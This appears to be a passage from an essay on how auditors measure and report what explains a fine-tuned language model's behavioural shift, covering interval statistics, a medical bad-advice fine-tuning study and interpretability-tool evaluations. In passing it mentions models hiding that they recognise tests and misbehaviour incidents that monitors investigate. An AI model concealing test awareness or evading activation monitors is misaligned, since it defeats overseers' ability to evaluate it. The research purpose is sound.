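The medical experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues contains enough numbers to work out a real share and most of its uncertainty. On its 93 urgent prompts, fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the urgent-care rate from 29.0% to 10.8%, and the patch at the third-to-last layer raised it to 22.6%. In whole prompts, the counts are 27, 10 and 21, so the necessity share is

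(21 − 10) ÷ (27 − 10) = 11 ÷ 17 ≈ 65%

Both counts are net changes. The 11 recovered prompts may not all be among the 17 lost ones, because the patch may have produced urgent-care advice on prompts where the reference model gave none.

The 95% interval for the recovery is 2.2 to 20.4 points. Dividing both ends by the fall of 18.3 points gives a share of 12% to 111%. This treats the fall as exact, although it has its own interval of 8.6 to 29.0 points. Combining the most extreme values of both would give 8% to 237%, which is too pessimistic, because the two quantities tend to be high or low together. Both subtract the updated model's rate:

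share = (patched rate − updated rate) ÷ (reference rate − updated rate)

Suppose the other two rates stay fixed and a new sample of prompts puts the updated rate at 14% instead of 10.8%. The share is then 8.6 ÷ 15.0, or 57%. If the new sample puts it at 7%, the share is 15.6 ÷ 22.0, or 71%. But if someone takes the numerator from one sample and the denominator from the other, the result is 39% or 104%. The auditor should therefore resample them together:

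1. Draw 93 prompts at random with replacement, and keep the answers from the reference, updated and patched models together for each prompt.
2. Calculate the three rates and the share.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the shares.

Ciaperoni and colleagues resampled the differences in this paired way but did not report an interval for their ratio. One can approximate it with Fieller's method, a standard way to find intervals for ratios. A share R is compatible with the data if

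|recovery − R × fall| ≤ 1.96 × standard error of (recovery − R × fall)

The published intervals imply standard errors of about 4.6 points for the recovery and 5.2 for the fall. The correlation between the two is unknown, but these are the results for three possible values:

| Correlation between recovery and fall | Approximate 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% to 174% |
| 0.5 | 19% to 128% |
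| 0.8 | 25% to 98% |

Even in the most favourable row, the experiment can't distinguish a layer that accounts for a quarter of the shift from one that accounts for nearly all of it. To narrow the interval to about ten points either side, the researchers would need roughly 850 prompts if the correlation is 0.8 and 1,850 if it is 0.5. The medical share is especially imprecise because the fall was only 17 prompts. If an interval for the fall included zero, the interval for the share might have no upper or lower limit.

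The choice of test matters as well:

| Test at the same layer | Share |
|---|---|
| Put reference activations into the updated model | 65% |
| Put updated activations into the reference model | 100% |
| Put reference activations into the updated model, and use the average safety grade | 110% |
| As in the first row, but measure the fall from a control model's rate | 46% |

The second row shows the sufficiency share. The updated activations lowered the reference model's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%, reproducing the whole fall. The sufficiency share is larger than the necessity share, as expected if changes in the last two layers can sustain part of the new behaviour on their own.

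The control in the last row is the model fine-tuned on correct advice, which Ciaperoni and colleagues call a placebo model. It recommended urgent care in 36.6% of cases, 25.8 percentage points more than the updated model. An auditor who wants to explain the effect of the bad advice, rather than of fine-tuning as a whole, could reasonably use that gap as her denominator. She should then take the patched activations from the placebo model, which the researchers did not do.

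Three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds produced patched rates of 22.6% to 23.7% and updated rates of 8.6% to 10.8%. Every pairing of a patched rate with an updated rate gives an explained share between 65% and 74%. This range is reassuring about the randomness of training, but it doesn't measure sampling error because all three runs used the same 93 prompts.

The 65% is also for a whole layer, which contains everything earlier layers had computed. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and found that features for confusion, acute injuries and some kinds of chest pain had become less active. They did not restore those features and measure the rate again, so the share these features explain is unknown.

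### Requirements and records

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten requirements for explaining a behavioural shift, in four groups:

| Group | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability | Measure both models in the same way; locate the change in particular parts; select differences that go with the change in behaviour |
| Validity | Hold up under paraphrased prompts and repeated training; separate the update's effect from that of fine-tuning in general |
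| Actionability | Make predictions that interventions can refute; identify something that engineers can change with few side effects |
| Monitoring | Find when during training the change appeared; link each claim to its data and settings; be clear and make calibrated claims |

The placebo serves the second validity requirement, and another of their experiments shows why it is needed. Adding the words "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent prompts made Llama-3.1-8B recommend urgent care significantly more often, but had almost no effect after the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice. These results don't show that the medical data caused this difference, because the added words also had no significant effect on a placebo model fine-tuned on creative writing, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not significant either.

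The demand for calibrated claims in the last group is weaker than a demand for statistical calibration. An auditor could label every finding correctly and still give 90% intervals that contain the true value only half the time.

They also filled in a "transition report" for the medical model. It identifies both models, measures the shift, lists the evidence and controls, suggests a remedy, and records open questions, such as when in training the change began. It proposes a causal chain from the fine-tuning data to the layer, then to the weakened symptom features and the lost advice, and states that intervention evidence supports only the layer's role. This is a good format, and adding the explained share with its interval would take one more line.

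The last part of the report relates the findings to the EU's AI Act. It interprets the Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to document changes, trace the causes of incidents, and repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a change that alters the system's risk profile. Article 3(23), on substantial modifications, sets no numerical threshold, so a fall of 18 points does not settle whether a new assessment is due. The report connects record-keeping with Article 12 and incident reports with Article 73, but cites no provision that calls for an explained share. It adds that the transition report does not itself establish compliance. These duties are more relevant to a medical assistant than to the travel company's refund chatbot, because high-risk systems are those that can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

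### Predicting experiments before running them

Auditors can become calibrated by predicting the results of experiments and comparing their confidence with how often they are right. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools improve such predictions. Its pipeline, CHIVE, searches a model's answers to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the pipeline renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

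The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A second language model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could use a tool that reads the first model's activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words), or an activation oracle (which answers questions about them).

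The table shows AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
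| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predicting models, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. For the natural-language autoencoder, the researchers found an explicit link in only 3 of 479 true claims. Its descriptions also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, so Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

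AUROC measures ranking, not calibration. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged but would make a calibrated forecaster miscalibrated. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether its answer would change if the user had not stated an opinion. It answered "yes" in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in none where it hadn't, so its accuracy was about 56%. It ranked the cases well enough to support much higher accuracy, but its threshold for "yes" was too high.

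Good calibration on these claims might not carry over to an audit either. The researchers made half of the claims true and left out edits with intermediate effects. Suppose that on such a balanced set, a forecaster is right 80% of the time when she says 80%. If only one edit in ten matters in a real audit, the same strength of evidence justifies only about 31%.

For an update, the auditor could seal her predictions about interventions before running them. She might write that restoring one of her three features will lower the rate of forbidden refunds by 5 to 12 points, or that restoring it together with an attention head will lower it by 15 to 25. If she is well calibrated, about 36 of 40 results should fall inside her 90% intervals. The interventions must differ enough from those she used to form her explanation, or the test will only measure how well she remembers earlier results. The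 expense is modest by the standards of model development. A CHIVE investigation for the evaluation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the model under study.

A good record would show that an auditor can predict the effects of similar interventions in this model, but not that she could find a cause she hadn't thought of. The evidence that interpretability tools help auditors find such causes is weak. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the autoencoder's suggested cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

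In a summary for Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like this one. Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, where there is often no experiment to check them against. In a note to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers says he expected the tools to be most useful in those cases, such as when a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested but doesn't say so. He still considers the experiment fair and lowered his opinion of the tools. That seems right, because although the result doesn't rule out that the tools work better where nobody can check them, an auditor can't base a calibrated figure on that possibility.

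### Scoring auditors on known changes

Researchers could also test the stated shares directly. They could train two small sets of extra weights, each of which makes a model grant more forbidden refunds, and add both to the reference model. They would run the model with neither set, with each alone, and with both to measure how much each contributes and how much the two interact. An auditor who receives only the reference and combined models would name components, state an interval for their share, and estimate how much of the rise in forbidden refunds comes from causes she has not found. The researchers would check her share by repeating her intervention on many thousands of prompts, and check her estimate of missed causes against what they planted.

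It takes about 140 independent audits to estimate, to within five percentage points either way, how often an auditor's 90% intervals contain the true share explained. The 56 models in AuditBench would give a margin of about eight points if they were independent, but they share 14 behaviours, so the real margin would be wider. Auditors in AuditBench also don't have to state the share they have explained.

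The test must also reward narrow intervals, because an auditor who always says "0% to 100%" will rarely be wrong. A standard score for 90% intervals does this, and lower is better:

score = width of the interval + 20 × distance from the interval to the true value

The distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. An auditor who says "60% to 80%" scores 20 if the truth is 70% and 120 if it is 85%. An auditor who says "0% to 100%" scores 100 in both cases.

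Like recall, calibration on planted changes might not carry over to natural ones. The auditor's intervals might be too narrow if natural updates spread their effects over more components.

### Proving a bound

A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to guarantee something about its behaviour on every prompt in a defined set, which avoids sampling error. Without an explanation, the only general method of proof is to run the model on every prompt. A model with 50,000 possible tokens has about 10^47 ten-token prompts. If someone can show that the model's output depends almost entirely on a few properties of the prompt, the proof only has to cover each combination of those properties and bound how much everything else could change the output.

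That limit has to hold in the worst case, so it can be much larger than the typical effect. Suppose the unexplained part of each of 30 layers could change a model's preference for granting a refund by up to 0.1, and that these effects simply add. They would mostly cancel in practice, leaving a total of perhaps 0.5, but the proof has to allow for 3.0. If the model's usual preference for one answer over the other is 2.0, the proof cannot guarantee which answer the model will prefer, even though the explanation is nearly complete. Splitting the unexplained parts into more cases strengthens the guarantee but lengthens the proof, until it approaches the brute-force check that the explanation was meant to replace.

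Bounding the effect of an update would require a bound on each model. If a proof showed that the reference model grants at most 25% of forbidden refunds and the updated model at least 40%, the shift would be at least 15 points. The measured shift is 50 points, so the explanations would guarantee 30% of it. The other 35 points might come from unknown causes, or from the proof allowing for worst cases that never occur together. The 30% is therefore a guaranteed minimum, not an explained share of the kind an intervention measures. It would hold even if there were causes nobody looked for, which no sampling method can guarantee.

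### Do auditors need a complete explanation?

The large laboratories have moved away from trying to explain everything. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests with a checkable result that stand in for the real goal, and argues that research can have a large effect without near-complete understanding. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that one influence was Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests, which did not need a full account of the model.

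Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had mainly aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour, but now favours work that could help safety within about 18 months. Lindsey gives three practical reasons: models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors need to read their activations; recent incidents of misbehaviour have to be investigated now; and a complete account has proved difficult to achieve.

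Other researchers still want one. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on the problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) traces the original argument for this work to a 2021 paper on transformer circuits. The argument is that models do unexpected things in new situations, and that someone who could read a model like source code might foresee a problem before it appeared in any test.

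Some new evidence also suggests that the task is easier than it looked. The company Goodfire argues that single neurons are more interpretable than researchers had assumed. According to testingthewaters' summary of its results, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons had one identifiable role. This is encouraging for complete accounts, but the 2.9% is an average over text and could hide larger errors in the rare behaviours an auditor cares about.

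On how much is explained, the two sides disagree mainly about missed causes. An auditor can measure the effect of three features without a complete account, and the pragmatic approach suits that task well. But to justify a figure for causes that nobody has looked for, the auditor would need a complete account or a proof that limits how much anything outside the account could contribute. If the laboratories are right that this isn't possible for now, nearly every audit will leave some of the change unexplained, and auditors should report that remainder as a result.

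### A statement an auditor could sign

Suppose the travel company's auditor repeats her test by returning the three features to their reference values, and again gets 40%. She should not sign the sentence "I am 95% confident that these features explain 32% to 48% of the change", because it leaves out the metric, the intervention and every error except sampling. With invented figures for the additional tests, she could sign this instead:

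| Statement | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| On 500 requests for forbidden refunds, drawn at random from customers' messages, the reference model granted 10% and the updated model 60%, a rise of 50 points (95% interval 45 to 55). | The behavioural shift, with sampling error only |
| Returning three named features to their reference values lowered the updated model's rate to 40%. This removed 40% of the rise (95% interval 32% to 48%). | The necessity share, with both parts of the ratio resampled together |
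| Giving the same features their updated values in the reference model raised its rate to 18%, or 16% of the rise. | The sufficiency share |
| Two other tests, chosen before any results were known, removed 25% and 55% of the rise. | Dependence on the choice of test; this range is not a confidence interval |
| Making changes of the same size to randomly chosen features removed 2% of the rise on average. | The effect of disturbing the model in general |
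| Of 40 sealed predictions about new interventions, each with 90% confidence, 34 proved right. | The auditor's calibration for similar interventions in this model |
| After the three features were restored, 60% of the rise remained, and its cause is unknown. | The unexplained remainder |
| In 1,000 other random customer messages, the updated model never revealed another customer's booking. With 95% confidence, it does so in fewer than 0.3% of such messages. | An upper limit for one behaviour, not the share of all changes found |
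| The auditor gives no probability that the update changed other behaviours, or that the three features act differently on requests unlike those tested. | Nothing; she has no record from which to calculate one |
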